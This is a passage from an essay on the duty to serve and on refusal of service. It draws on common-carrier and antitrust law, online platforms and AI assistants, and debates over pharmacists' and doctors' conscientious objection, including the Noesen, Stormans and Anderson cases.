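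Ray argues that *Munn* confused the law, because the public has some interest in the use of almost any business property. In his account, American law before 1868 regulated two kinds of business: those that held themselves out to carry goods or passengers for everyone or to lodge travellers, and those that had accepted a privilege from the state, such as a legal monopoly, public money or the power to take land for their lines. A gas company with an exclusive franchise to supply a city, for example, could not choose which residents to serve. Ray would discard market power as a separate test.

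On this account, a shop acquires no new duty when its only competitor retires. Ray may well be right about how courts understood carriers in 1868. But *Munn* was about whether a legislature could respond to a new kind of dominance, and the older case law doesn't show that such a response would be wrong. The idea of a bargain with the state also explains why a privileged firm's customer can complain even if she has alternatives, but not why she should have no complaint against an equally powerful firm that received no privilege.

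### Grounds for turning people away

Sitaraman, in *Deplatforming* (Yale Law Journal, 2023), surveys the rules for inns, transport, communications, energy and banking in the United States. He finds that businesses in these fields had neither an absolute duty to serve nor an absolute right to exclude. An innkeeper could refuse a guest when the inn was full. Businesses could also refuse people who did not pay, who endangered others or who made the service worse, and they often had to refuse illegal uses.

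In 1940, for example, a federal court in Ohio upheld Western Union's decision to cut off a customer who was using its telegraph wires to send illegal gambling information from racetracks to bookmakers. The court said the company would have had to cut off service even if its terms had not mentioned illegal use. Railways could refuse to carry explosives and could keep a drunk passenger off the train until he was sober. In Iowa, a telephone company disconnected a man who kept breaking into his neighbours' calls on a shared line. The state's supreme court approved in 1909, partly because the company had warned him first.

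Banks have to block transactions with people on government sanctions lists. They also choose to turn away some applicants, usually after checking a reporting agency's record of bounced checks and unpaid overdraft fees. According to some reports, a single entry can keep a person from opening an account for five years. Since many banks consult the same agencies, one bank's complaint can lead others to refuse the same customer without any agreement between them. Sitaraman thinks excluding a person altogether requires better evidence and a better appeals process than forbidding one kind of use.

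The provider's own conscience is not one of these grounds. In *Brown v. Memphis & C.R. Co.* (1880), railway staff had put a Black woman off the ladies' car, and the company claimed she was a notorious courtesan. Sitaraman thinks the real motive was probably her race. The judge told the jury that a carrier "has nothing to do with the morals of his passengers" if they behave properly on the journey. An earlier treatise on railway law had also ruled out refusals based on a passenger's politics, religion or occupation.

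Carriers sometimes had more freedom to refuse passengers on moral grounds than the judge in *Brown* suggested. In 1835 Justice Joseph Story, hearing a case about a steamboat passenger who solicited business for a stagecoach line, wrote that the boat's owners need not admit people of "doubtful or dissolute or suspicious" character. His main example was a suspected thief, whom the owners could exclude to protect other passengers, but his wording covers more than theft.

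Moral disapproval could justify exclusion when lawmakers turned it into a rule. After the Civil War, Congress banned lottery advertisements, obscene material and anything promoting abortion from the mail. These rules expressed Congress's moral judgement and did not let postmasters apply their own. Sitaraman considers this kind of exclusion the most controversial, because social norms also explain how a duty to serve everyone could coexist with racial segregation. Some modern cases are less clear. In 2021 the website OnlyFans announced a ban on pornography, citing requests from its banks and payment companies, and dropped the plan within a week. Mastercard had presented its new rules that year as a measure against illegal content.

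These cases mostly concern providers who disapproved of the customer, whereas the objecting pharmacist disapproves of the product. A closer comparison is a railway owner who refuses to carry whisky because he thinks drinking is wrong. Carriers could refuse alcohol where local law forbade its transport, but none of the grounds Sitaraman lists would cover this owner's objection. If the duty comes from offering a service to the public, he might have avoided it by never offering to carry alcohol. Railways also differ from a small pharmacy because the company owes the duty and can usually assign the work to an employee who does not object.

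### Refusing to deal with a competitor

Competition law sometimes requires a dominant firm to deal with others. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), several Midwestern towns had set up their own electricity utilities. Otter Tail, which had previously offered the towns retail service, refused to sell these utilities wholesale power or to use its lines to carry power they had bought elsewhere. As Sitaraman recounts, the Supreme Court held that the refusals were anticompetitive and violated antitrust law. Otter Tail had refused in order to keep the towns as customers.

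Lower American courts developed a doctrine of "essential facilities" from such cases. It requires a monopolist to share a facility that a competitor needs and cannot reasonably duplicate, if sharing is feasible. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a New York law firm sued Verizon for giving poor network access to rival telephone companies, including AT&T, which served the firm. The Supreme Court held that Verizon's failure to help its rivals did not violate antitrust law. It said that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine, and it declined to adopt or reject it. Three justices would instead have rejected the claim because the law firm was only a customer of the injured rival.

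The EU's Court of Justice also set a demanding test in *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to pay to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network, the only one that covered the country. The Court held that a refusal would be an abuse of dominance only if the network was indispensable and the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher and had no objective justification. The publisher could still sell papers by post and in kiosks, even if less conveniently. The network did not count as indispensable just because a newspaper with so few readers could not afford its own. By a similarly strict standard, a pharmacy 50 miles away might count as an alternative even for the teenager without a car.

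The Court relaxed this test for some digital platforms in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025. Google had refused to let an Italian company's app for finding and booking car chargers work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. The Court held that the app's developer did not have to show that access was indispensable, because Google had built the platform for other companies' apps as well as its own. Google could still refuse if the app threatened the platform's security or making it compatible was technically impossible. The judgment resembles the older argument about holding oneself out, since a firm that opens its platform to others takes on duties it would not otherwise have.

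In each of these cases the refusal harmed a competitor or another business. Drivers may benefit if they can use the charging app, but the law protects them indirectly, by protecting competition between suppliers. Competition law would be more useful to a second pharmacist who could not get supplies from a dominant wholesaler than to a woman who could not get the pill from the only pharmacist in town. A pharmacist who refuses on grounds of conscience loses a sale and usually gains no advantage over anyone, so his refusal is not the kind of conduct that competition law is mainly meant to prevent.

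### Online platforms as common carriers

In *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute* (2021), Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that legislators might be able to treat large online platforms as common carriers. The case began when President Trump blocked critics on Twitter, and it became moot after he left office. Thomas argued that a platform could have substantial market power even if it was not the only way to communicate. He wrote that a traveller can avoid a toll bridge by swimming across the river, but that market power depends on whether the alternatives are comparable. His test resembles the idea that dominance depends on how hard it is to go elsewhere.

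Florida and Texas then passed laws restricting how large social media companies could remove posts or ban users, and both states invoked common-carrier law. One federal appeals court held that the platforms were not carriers and that Florida could not force them to become carriers. Another upheld the Texas law, although only one of its judges relied on the common-carrier argument in the part of the decision that Ray discusses. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because neither court had properly examined everything the laws covered. The majority did not discuss common carriers, and Justice Samuel Alito criticised the omission.

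The main objection to these laws is that they interfere with the platforms' own freedom of speech. The majority in *Moody* explained that the First Amendment protects a business that compiles and curates other people's speech from having to include messages it would rather leave out. Ray adds that a legislature cannot remove a constitutional right simply by calling a business a common carrier. Otherwise it could take the right away from any newspaper or bookshop by changing a definition.

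Supporters of carriage can reply that a telephone company must connect calls regardless of the callers' opinions, and nobody thinks the calls express the company's views. This reply works for a service that passes messages along unchanged, but is less convincing for a social media feed, where the company chooses what to show and in what order. Ray partly accepts this distinction. He thinks internet service providers have duties like those of carriers because they use public rights of way to build their networks, but that social media platforms have neither accepted a comparable privilege nor carried physical goods or passengers.

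Even if platforms were carriers, they could exclude some users. Sitaraman points out that telegraph, gas and railway companies had terms of service, which left both their duty to serve and their power to exclude in place. He thinks the older rules would have permitted Twitter's ban on President Trump because the company based it on incitement to violence, but would not have permitted a ban merely for holding certain political views.

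An AI assistant is harder to compare with a carrier, because it composes an answer instead of delivering the user's message to someone else. A duty to carry out every lawful request would make the developer produce text it objects to. A narrower duty could require the developer to accept any paying customer but let it forbid particular uses, much as a railway had to accept passengers but could refuse their explosives. That would stop a developer from excluding people it disliked, but it would not help a user whose request the assistant declines for everyone.

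The free-speech objection also depends on whether the assistant's answers are the developer's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves an AI system to decide which posts are hateful. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. That suit concerned harm from what a chatbot wrote, but if courts extended her view to refusals, a developer would find it harder to claim that a duty to serve forced it to speak. It could still object on grounds of conscience to helping with the user's project.

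## The argument that a licensed monopoly forfeits the right to refuse

In the London Dock Company's case, the court held that anyone who took the benefit of a monopoly had to perform the duty attached to it. Several bioethicists reason similarly about doctors and pharmacists, because the law keeps their competitors out too. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The state forbids anyone outside a licensed profession to supply a service.
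2. Members of the profession gain from the ban.
3. The ban leaves people who want the service with nowhere else to go.
4. Those who gain from leaving people with nowhere else to go owe them the lawful services they control.
5. Members of the profession therefore may not refuse these services on personal grounds.

None of these steps depends on refusal being coercive. If they are sound, they explain why a pharmacist owes a woman the pill. The moralised view of coercion requires such an explanation but cannot provide one.

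The law professor Charo (2005), in *The Celestial Fire of Conscience*, wrote that by granting a monopoly the states "turn the profession into a kind of public utility". She was answering professionals who considered contraception and abortion lifestyle choices rather than medical care. She thought they would have a better case if others were free to offer these services. But she stopped short of the fifth step, arguing that the profession as a whole must make sure every patient is served, while individual members may step aside if a working system of counselling and referral exists.

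In the BMJ article *Conscientious objection in medicine*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu (2006) reached a stricter conclusion without relying on monopoly, so his argument would apply even if anyone could practise medicine. He held that the law and the fair distribution of resources settle what patients should receive, and that people unwilling to offer legal, beneficial care "should not be doctors". Snyder Belousek (2026) notes in *Do not harm* that Savulescu tolerated objections that leave the quality and efficiency of public medicine intact.

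In *Why medical professionals have no moral claim to conscientious objection accommodation*, Schuklenk and Smalling (2017) argue from both the monopoly and doctors' choice to join it. They add that nobody can test whether an objector's beliefs are true, or even whether he holds them. They conclude that doctors have no moral claim to an exemption, even if a willing colleague is available. Their argument gives a pharmacist in the city no claim to refuse, whereas Charo's version allows him to refuse if the woman gets proper help finding another pharmacist.

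### The grocer who would not sell beef

Cholbi (2018), in *Public cartels, private conscience*, gives the fullest defence of the argument. He imagines a Hindu grocer, Bhojan, whose low prices and good products have left it the only grocer in town. It won't sell beef, and the nearest shop that does is half a day's drive away. A beef-lover called LeBoeuf finds this inconvenient, but Cholbi thinks he has no legitimate complaint. Then the town council starts licensing grocers. It also requires every household to own an emergency kit, issues coupons for supplies from Bhojan, and pays for staff training and research into packaging. LeBoeuf still can't buy beef in town, but Cholbi thinks Bhojan now wrongs him, because LeBoeuf's friends may no longer open an unlicensed shop and his taxes support a business that puts its own moral views above his.

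Bhojan is equally dominant before and after the council acts. So if Cholbi is right, the duty to sell comes from the state's protection, and being the only grocer in town is not enough to create it.

He calls a business with this kind of protection a public cartel, and his main example is American medicine, where doctors clearly gain from government policy. Practising without a licence in California can bring three years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Governments also raise demand for doctors by requiring vaccinations and medical examinations, and when he wrote they were spending about $15 billion a year on graduate medical training.

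It is less clear that the licence leaves people with nowhere else to go. It keeps out untrained sellers, but a trained pharmacist who is willing to dispense the pill can get a licence and open across the street. If nobody does, the town is probably too small for two pharmacies. The ban on unlicensed sales matters more for a drug that a grocer could sell safely, because the grocer could sell it profitably with fewer customers than a pharmacy needs. For a drug that only a pharmacist could dispense competently, abolishing the licence would not give the woman another safe supplier.

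Kelleher (2010), in *Emergency Contraception and Conscientious Objection*, questions whether professionals owe anyone something in return for what they gain from licensing. Customers gain too, because licensing protects them from incompetent sellers. He imagines Bill, who agrees to help John move house for $200 on condition that he can leave, with full pay, if his wife goes into labour. Bill gets a freedom that John does not, but John thought the deal worth making and it is not unfair. The public might likewise give pharmacists both a monopoly and a right to refuse.

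Many American states did something like this. Charo counted at least 45 with laws protecting doctors who refused to perform abortions, and Cantor and Baum note that Oregon's assisted-dying law let professionals, including pharmacists, decline to take part. A licence granted on those terms doesn't commit its holder to serving everyone. The critic has to argue that the state should have set different terms, which doesn't follow from the monopoly alone. Cholbi answers that people who have given up the freedom to buy elsewhere could reasonably insist on getting every lawful service in return. This is plausible for a service they badly need, but less so for one they can easily do without.

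Kelleher's criticism does not help the objector much, because he thinks all pharmacists should have to dispense emergency contraception anyway. He cites women's interest in controlling their own reproduction and the many other careers open to someone who objects.

### Whether the duty falls on every member

A hospital may have to keep a surgeon on call every night, but it doesn't follow that each of its surgeons has to be there every night. Cholbi agrees with Charo that the duty belongs in the first place to the profession. Individual members can have an exemption as long as patients can still get the service without an unreasonable burden and the rest of the profession agrees. If only one member is in a position to provide it, the duty falls on that person. His example is a women's health professional in the Oklahoma panhandle, at the only facility within hundreds of miles able to perform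 abortions, who might have to perform them against her own convictions. (Oklahoma has since banned nearly all abortions.)

Dominance can therefore matter without making a refusal coercive. The licence creates a duty for the whole profession, and a member has to carry it out when no other member is willing. A lifeguard may go to lunch while a colleague watches the water, but has to stay if the colleague has gone home. Similarly, a pharmacist can gain a duty to serve when his competitor closes.

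However, the profession could also meet its duty by paying a willing pharmacist to visit the town twice a week, or by paying for a courier. If it has done neither, the objector is bearing the burden of his colleagues' neglect and has a fair complaint against them. The woman still needs her pill by this evening, but his complaint suggests that his duty should last only until the profession has made better arrangements.

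Wicclair (2006), in *Pharmacies, pharmacists, and conscientious objection*, divides the responsibility differently, between the pharmacy's licence holder and its staff pharmacists. The licence holder has to dispense the medicines the local population needs, and this duty can override a claim of conscience. A staff pharmacist has more room to object, within limits set by patients' needs. Illinois took a similar approach in 2005, when its governor placed the duty on pharmacies. A chain store, like a railway, can then give the work to an employee who doesn't object. The owner of the town's only pharmacy is also its only pharmacist, so he would have to hire someone or dispense the pill himself.

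### What people agree to when they join

Schuklenk and Smalling point out that nobody has to become a doctor, and that medical schools turn away many capable applicants who might be willing to do the whole job. Cholbi contrasts doctors, who can leave the profession and keep every other right, with conscripts, who may go to prison if the state rejects their objection.

Taking a job usually means accepting its known duties. But for someone who qualified where the law allowed objections, those duties came with an exception, so the appeal to voluntary choice can support the objector. Savulescu and Schuklenk (2016), in *Doctors Have no Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying*, recognise that many doctors joined the profession expecting to be able to object. They reply that medicine changes greatly over a career that may last 40 years, and that society may change the rules on objection too.

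The reply is weakest when a service becomes lawful midway through someone's career, as assisted dying did for Canadian doctors after a Supreme Court ruling. Schuklenk and Smalling compare these doctors to academics whose universities make them teach online. But an academic who dislikes online courses thinks they are bad teaching, while many of these doctors think they are being asked to kill. Leaving medicine at 55 is also much harder than choosing another degree at 18. Schuklenk and Smalling accept that society should try to accommodate doctors who have long practised under the old rules, but they don't think these doctors have a right to be accommodated.

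The argument from choice therefore works best for people who have not yet joined. Savulescu and Schuklenk would have medical schools screen applicants for relevant objections and write the requirements into contracts. They cite Sweden and Finland, which give doctors no legal right to object and still recruit enough of them. This is good evidence that such a rule need not cause a shortage, but it is weaker evidence for a country like Italy, where about 70 per cent of gynaecologists object to performing abortions, according to a figure that Schuklenk and Smalling cite. *Origin of "Conscientious Objection" in Health Care*, a 2025 paper, proposes phasing out conscientious objection without forcing any doctor to provide abortions.

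### Doctors at executions

Cato Institute's *Conscientious Objectors*, a reply to Charo, asks whether people who want to compel pharmacists would also compel anaesthetists to take part in executions. After Savulescu's article appeared, the Israeli physician Shimon Glick asked a similar question about countries that permit torture (BioEdge, 2026). If professionals must supply every lawful service their licence reserves to them, a legislature could require doctors to carry out executions by changing the law.

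A defender can narrow the argument to services that patients want for themselves. Most condemned prisoners do not want to be executed, and the state could have someone other than a doctor carry out the execution. This answers most of the objection, but a prisoner who is going to die anyway might well want an anaesthetist there to prevent pain.

*Rethinking Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (Giubilini, Schuklenk and colleagues, 2025), a recent statement of the argument against objection, holds that "state-sanctioned monopoly providers" owe eligible patients the services they request, at least when these meet professional standards and serve the patients' interests. It treats executions as a hard case. On its view, a doctor may refuse to attend one if professional standards rule it out, but not simply because she thinks it wrong. Professional standards change, however, and Schuklenk and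 Smalling themselves observe that a president of the Canadian Medical Association came to call assisted dying a "therapeutic service". If a medical association came to approve of executions, a doctor who still thought them murder would have to argue that the new standard was bad medical ethics, which is the same kind of argument an objector to abortion can make.

Savulescu and Schuklenk use a firing squad to argue that sharing a wrong with others does not reduce one's responsibility for it. They write that a member of a ten-man squad who believes the death penalty is unjust should put down his rifle, even if he knows that the other nine will kill the prisoner. But the example also seems to show someone rightly refusing a lawful task because of his own moral beliefs. They could reply that he should then resign. They do apply their rule to their own convictions. They believe it is wrong to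 destroy spare embryos that infertile couples or researchers could use, yet they think a fertility specialist who agrees with them should destroy the embryos if the patients want it.

### Conscience as part of medicine

Defenders of medical conscience deny that a doctor's job is to supply whatever the law allows. According to Schuklenk and Smalling, the physician and ethicist Daniel Sulmasy describes conscience as the conviction that one should act on one's own understanding of morality, together with the will to do so. If he is right, a doctor cannot easily set her conscience aside, because it also guides the rest of her work. Curlin and Tollefsen (2019), in *Conscience and the Way of Medicine*, trace the dispute to rival accounts of what medicine is for and criticise what they call the "provider of services model". Hayes and Bicek (2026), in *Conscience Protections Keep Medicine Ethical*,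 make the popular version of the case by asking readers whether they would prefer a physician who follows her conscience.

Most people would want a doctor whose conscience makes her careful and honest. It is harder to say whether a patient should want a doctor with a conscience when she is the only one available and her conscience forbids the treatment he needs. Doctors seem drawn both to following their conscience and to providing the treatment. In a 2009 survey by Lawrence and Curlin, which Cholbi cites, a majority of American physicians agreed that a physician should never do what he believes is morally wrong, and a majority also agreed that physicians sometimes have to provide services they believe are wrong.

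Snyder Belousek tries to defend conscientious objection with assumptions its critics could share. He supposes that medicine aims at health and that doctors should not harm their patients' health without a medical reason. One doctor might refuse a procedure because this professional rule forbids it, and another because she believes it is wrong to harm anybody. If the procedure would damage the patient's body without treating any diagnosed condition, both refusals serve the aim of medicine. He concludes that acting on conscience can be compatible with a doctor's obligations.

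That is a good reply to anyone who thinks every conscience-based refusal is unprofessional. However, Giubilini and colleagues could accept the second doctor's refusal on the first doctor's grounds. The example also doesn't involve a patient who loses a medical benefit because nobody else will provide it, so it mostly doesn't address the monopoly argument.

### Selling the pill without a pharmacist

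The Cato Institute favours the usual libertarian remedy of removing the monopoly, in this case by letting women buy contraceptives over the counter. It complains that the state requires pharmacists to have a licence and then uses the licence to make them do things they find morally offensive.

Fenton and Lomasky start from a similar belief in liberty but accept that the licence exists. According to McLeod, they hold that citizens generally owe one another only non-interference, and that professionals may choose whom to serve except in emergencies. They argue that licensing makes this relationship unequal, because it shields pharmacists from competition and limits where customers can buy. The state may therefore compensate customers by restricting pharmacists' freedom. Kelleher reports that they would forbid refusals in rural Kansas but permit them in New York City, where customers can easily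 go elsewhere.

Savulescu and Schuklenk, who oppose conscientious objection, also suggest "demonopolizing" the disputed services if societies continue to tolerate refusals. They see no reason why only doctors could competently provide contraception, abortion or assisted dying, but they admit that training and supervising others to provide them would be cumbersome and expensive.

The United States has loosened the rules on levonorgestrel in stages. In August 2006 the Food and Drug Administration allowed adults to buy it without a prescription, but, as Kelleher describes, pharmacy staff still had to check each buyer's age. The change saved women a visit to the doctor but didn't help a woman whose only pharmacist refused to sell the drug. The age limit has since been removed, and American grocers may now stock it. So if the grocer in the one-pharmacy town doesn't sell it, the law is no longer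 the reason, and the licensed-monopoly argument gives the woman little claim on the pharmacist. The argument still applies to ulipristal, which needs a prescription. Loosening a licence allows more sellers but doesn't guarantee that any will stock the drug, and it is a poor remedy for drugs that are dangerous without a pharmacist's advice.

### A compromise that depends on other pharmacies

The most widely held view is that professionals have a limited right to object. Brock (2008), in *Conscientious refusal by physicians and pharmacists*, calls this the "conventional compromise". It allows professionals to refuse if they inform the patient, refer her and spare her an unreasonable burden. Wicclair also favours a compromise. Deans (2013), in *Conscientious objections in pharmacy practice in Great Britain*, adds that the pharmacist's reasons must rest on the profession's core values. She also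 denies that a pharmacist can claim a blanket exemption from a standard service, even if customers can get it elsewhere.

Under the compromise, whether a pharmacist may refuse depends on what other pharmacists do. Suppose a town has two pharmacies and both owners object to the pill. Either may refuse if the other will sell it, so once one refuses, the other has to serve everybody, though his objection is just as sincere. The compromise doesn't settle which of them must dispense the pill, and it would be odd to pick whoever objected last. Taking turns would be fairer, but each would then have to do what he believes is wrong half the time.

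Schuklenk and Smalling argue that every exemption also gives willing colleagues an unfair share of unpopular work. The burden on a patient depends on where the willing providers are as well as how many there are. The Canadian Medical Association's ethics director told a parliamentary committee that access to assisted dying would not be a problem because 30 per cent of doctors were willing to help. Schuklenk and Smalling reply that this does not help a dying patient in a remote area where all the doctors object.

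The compromise, like the common view, distinguishes the city from the one-pharmacy town, but without the claim that the town's pharmacist coerces anyone.

McLeod doubts that the burden in the city is as small as it looks. Some women are too embarrassed to ask for emergency contraception even once, and she thinks a pharmacist's moral objection may stop others from asking again. Another pharmacy nearby doesn't help a woman who gives up and goes home. A sign in the window or an online list of willing pharmacies would reduce this problem.

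### Whether referring is taking part

Some objectors think the compromise would make them do what they object to. A shopkeeper who won't sell a gun to a man he suspects of planning a murder wouldn't give him the address of another gun shop either. Christian doctors' groups in Ontario objected in this way when the province's medical regulator required doctors to refer patients for services they would not provide. According to Schuklenk and Smalling, the groups called the rule "unconscionable". The Ontario Divisional Court upheld it in 2018. Giubilini and colleagues quote the judges as writing that the doctors had no common-law or property right to practise medicine, "much less a constitutionally protected right".

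The philosopher Robert Card, whose argument Kelleher discusses, thinks complicity makes the compromise unstable, because a pharmacist who refers a woman is still part of the chain of events that leads to her taking the pill. Card infers that the compromise relies on a moral difference between doing something and allowing it, which he thinks a committed objector would deny. Kelleher answers that objectors plainly accept the difference, since a pharmacist who resigns to avoid dispensing the pill doesn't feel equally bound to stop others from selling it. Objectors complain that referring is itself an act. To show that referring is less serious than dispensing, the state would have to judge how wrong each one is, and Kelleher thinks a religiously neutral state can't do that.

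Brock rejects the complicity objection, partly because a woman in a city could find another pharmacy without help, so referring her contributes very little. But such a referral is also of little use to her. The more she needs one, perhaps because only one distant clinic offers the service, the more the objector helps bring about what he thinks is wrong. Someone who objects to contraception itself still has a weaker case than the shopkeeper with the gun, because the objector doesn't believe that sending her elsewhere will get anyone killed.

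Often someone else could make the referral. Charo wanted a genuine system for counselling and referring patients, and a health department could run one by telephone, so the pharmacist would only have to display the number. Some might consider even that participation. Charo compares this broad notion of complicity to that of taxpayers who claim a right not to fund embryo research, and few people think a state could honour every such claim.

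### Tribunals, payments and quotas

Eva and Hugh LaFollette proposed that objecting professionals, like conscripts, should have to show that their beliefs are plausible, sincere and central to their lives. A tribunal might ask a pharmacist who regards emergency contraception as killing whether he also opposes capital punishment and modern warfare. Kelleher wonders where such questioning would end, and whether the tribunal could demand that a religious objector explain why God permits suffering. Schuklenk and Smalling doubt that anyone can verify sincerity.

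A tribunal could test sincerity by what an objector is prepared to give up. American conscripts who won an exemption usually had to do alternative service, and a pharmacist could be required to pay for a courier to bring the drug from the next town. Someone refusing only to avoid trouble would have less reason to persist. Such a requirement would also answer Charo's complaint that today's objectors want "conscience without consequence", a phrase she takes from the columnist Ellen Goodman. Testing only sincerity would not help the woman who needs the pill, since a sincere refusal obstructs her as much as an insincere one.

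Other proposals aim to increase the number of willing providers. Cholbi suggests forgiving the student loans of doctors who set up practice where a service is scarce. Lyus, responding to Schuklenk and Smalling, points out that abortion providers don't divide neatly into willing providers and objectors, and that many feel ambivalent about the work. Some doctors who now stay out of it might therefore take it on with more pay or support.

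The paper *Quotas* (2020) proposes a different kind of limit, so that a health service can employ objectors and still have enough staff who will perform abortions. A hospital with twenty gynaecologists could do this without making any of them act against their beliefs, but a town with one pharmacist cannot unless somebody pays for a second.

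## Pharmacists who refuse where there is one pharmacy

Three American court cases bear on whether access to another pharmacy matters. In the first, the pharmacist refused to transfer the prescription to another pharmacy. In the second, more than thirty pharmacies within five miles stocked the drug. In the third, a woman in a small town drove about a hundred miles in winter to get her prescription filled. The objector lost on the main point each time, and no court based its decision on how far away the next pharmacy was.

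### The pharmacist who would not transfer a prescription

In July 2002 Amanda Renz went to the Kmart pharmacy in Menomonie, Wisconsin, for a refill of her birth-control pills. Neil Noesen, whom an agency had placed there, asked whether she intended to use them for contraception. When she said yes, he refused to refill the prescription or to tell her where else she could get it filled. The managing pharmacist had agreed to come in whenever Noesen refused, but couldn't that day.

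Renz took her empty packet to a Wal-Mart pharmacy. The pharmacist there phoned Noesen for the details needed to transfer the prescription, but Noesen refused to give them because he thought this would be taking part in contraception. Renz got her pills two days later, after missing the first dose.

Wisconsin's pharmacy board reprimanded Noesen and put conditions on his licence. It found that a pharmacist who objects must make sure the patient has another way to get the medicine. In *Noesen v. State of Wisconsin Department of Regulation and Licensing* (2008), the state's Court of Appeals upheld the reprimand and the conditions but told the board to reconsider charging him the full costs. The court didn't need to settle the exact standard because Noesen hadn't done even what he had earlier proposed to his agency, which was to offer to call the prescriber or hand back an unfilled prescription.

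Noesen argued that one missed pill raised the risk of pregnancy by only 0.2 per cent. The court replied that potential harm was enough and that Renz had also suffered from the worry. It rejected his claim of conscience because the conditions let him keep refusing to dispense contraceptives, as long as he told pharmacies in advance what he would decline to do and how patients would still get their medicine.

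There was a willing pharmacist at the Wal-Mart, but Renz could not use him while Noesen withheld her prescription details. Noesen had in effect made himself her only supplier. His conduct is close to that of the hypothetical pharmacist who keeps a paper prescription, and it is the kind of obstruction that Zimmerman's prevention test identifies. Even so, Noesen demanded nothing of her. The case is good evidence that a profession can tolerate refusal and still punish obstruction, but it doesn't show what a pharmacist owes a customer when he refuses without obstructing her and no other pharmacist is available.

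### Thirty pharmacies within five miles

The Stormans family owns Ralph's Thriftway, a grocery shop and pharmacy in Olympia, Washington. They will not stock emergency contraception because they believe stopping a fertilised egg from implanting takes a life. Ralph's staff referred customers to other pharmacies. The nearest one Justice Alito listed was 1.9 miles away.

In 2007 the state's pharmacy regulator adopted a rule requiring pharmacies to deliver lawfully prescribed drugs promptly, with no exception for an owner's beliefs. The family sued, together with two pharmacists who worked elsewhere. They won at trial, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the decision in *Stormans, Inc. v. Wiesman* (2015), and in June 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

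The appeals court asked whether the rules applied to everyone regardless of motive, and concluded that they did. The state then needed only a rational connection between the rules and the legitimate aim of safe and timely access to medicine. Washington did not have to show that customers in Olympia had trouble finding the drug, and the court did not decide whether Ralph's had harmed anyone.

The regulator had refused to let pharmacies refer customers elsewhere on grounds of conscience, and the Ninth Circuit thought it had good reasons. Handing over a drug on the spot is always faster than sending someone to another shop, though in Olympia the difference is a few minutes. In rural areas the journey may make a time-sensitive drug less effective, a concern that carries less weight in Olympia. Witnesses had also described how a referral could shame a woman into giving up. This reason resembles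 McLeod's objection and could apply wherever a pharmacist turns a woman away.

Alito, joined by two other justices, thought the state had undermined its own case. It had formally agreed during the litigation that referrals of this kind "do not pose a threat to timely access" to prescribed drugs, including Plan B, a brand of levonorgestrel. The trial judge had also found that no customer of Ralph's had ever failed to get emergency contraception in time. Alito also objected that the rules let a pharmacy turn away patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, even though these patients are particularly likely to lack transport.

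His argument is strong for Olympia but weaker as a case against having any rule, because a regulator must also consider towns where a referral means an hour's drive. Washington could have allowed referrals only where another pharmacy nearby had the drug in stock. That would have let Ralph's refer customers elsewhere and still protected rural customers, though, like the conventional compromise, it would have made each objector's duty depend on his competitors.

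### A hundred miles in January

Andrea Anderson lived in McGregor, Minnesota. On 21 January 2019 the town's pharmacy received her prescription for ella, a brand of ulipristal. It had none in stock and ordered some for the next day. The pharmacist in charge, George Badeaux, read on the label that the drug might work by keeping a fertilised egg from implanting. He was willing to dispense drugs that only prevent ovulation but was unwilling to dispense ella.

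A colleague who would dispense the drug was due at work the next day, but snow was forecast. Badeaux called Anderson, told her that his beliefs prevented him from dispensing it, and warned her that the colleague might not make it in. He mentioned a pharmacy in Aitkin, but said she might "run into trouble" at the Shopko there.

Anderson couldn't get the drug from the CVS in Aitkin either. She eventually found a Walgreens that could order it in Brainerd, more than an hour from her house. NewsNation's *Minnesota court rules pharmacist discriminated against woman in denying emergency contraception* put the round trip at about 100 miles. She drove there on 22 January and got the pill. Badeaux's colleague did reach work in McGregor that day.

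With hindsight, she could have stayed at home and got the drug on the same day, but when she had to decide, one pharmacy had promised it and the other might have nobody willing to hand it over. A back-up pharmacist who might not get through on the roads is little help to someone who has only a few days. *Anderson v. Thrifty White*, a page by Gender Justice, which represented her, gives a harsher account, in which pharmacists judged and misled her over three days. The facts above come from the appeals court, which had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the jury's verdict for the defendants.

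The jury found in 2022 that neither Badeaux nor the pharmacy had discriminated against Anderson. It put the emotional harm he had caused her at $25,000, but she could not collect it without a finding of discrimination. In *Anderson v. Aitkin Pharmacy Services, LLC* (2024), three judges of the Minnesota Court of Appeals reversed part of the result. Minnesota's Human Rights Act bars people in business from intentionally refusing to deal with someone because of sex, which it defines to include pregnancy. The judges held that Badeaux had done this by refusing Anderson because she might be pregnant. They found it irrelevant that he bore her no hostility and was content for a colleague or another pharmacy to supply her.

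The colleague did affect the pharmacy's own liability. The pharmacy had ordered the drug and had someone willing to dispense it, so the jury could reasonably find that the business had not refused her. But the Minnesota Court of Appeals ordered a new trial on a separate claim, that the pharmacy had denied her "full and equal enjoyment" of its services. The trial judge had told the jury that this claim required her to have suffered a "material disadvantage". The appeals court held that the Act sets no such threshold, partly because laws of this kind also protect people's dignity.

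Gender Justice's *First-of-its-kind decision finds pharmacist discriminated in not filling a valid emergency* (2024) describes the ruling as the first in the United States to treat such a refusal as sex discrimination. The case went back to the trial court for the new trial and for a trial on damages against Badeaux. The Minnesota Court of Appeals' *Significant Decisions* (2024), which notes later appeals up to December of that year, records no review of the case by the state's Supreme Court.

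Two things limit what the ruling can prove. Badeaux had not argued that the constitution protected him, so the judges left open whether religious freedom might have excused him. Their reasoning also depends on his motive, not on Anderson's lack of alternatives. A pharmacist in Minneapolis with the same motive would apparently be just as liable, even with a competitor next door. A pharmacist who objected to all contraception, as Noesen did, might not be liable, though a woman in McGregor would find the pill just as hard to get from him. The judges distinguished an earlier federal ruling that an employer's health plan could exclude contraception without discriminating on grounds of pregnancy.

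### Protecting the pharmacist or binding the pharmacy

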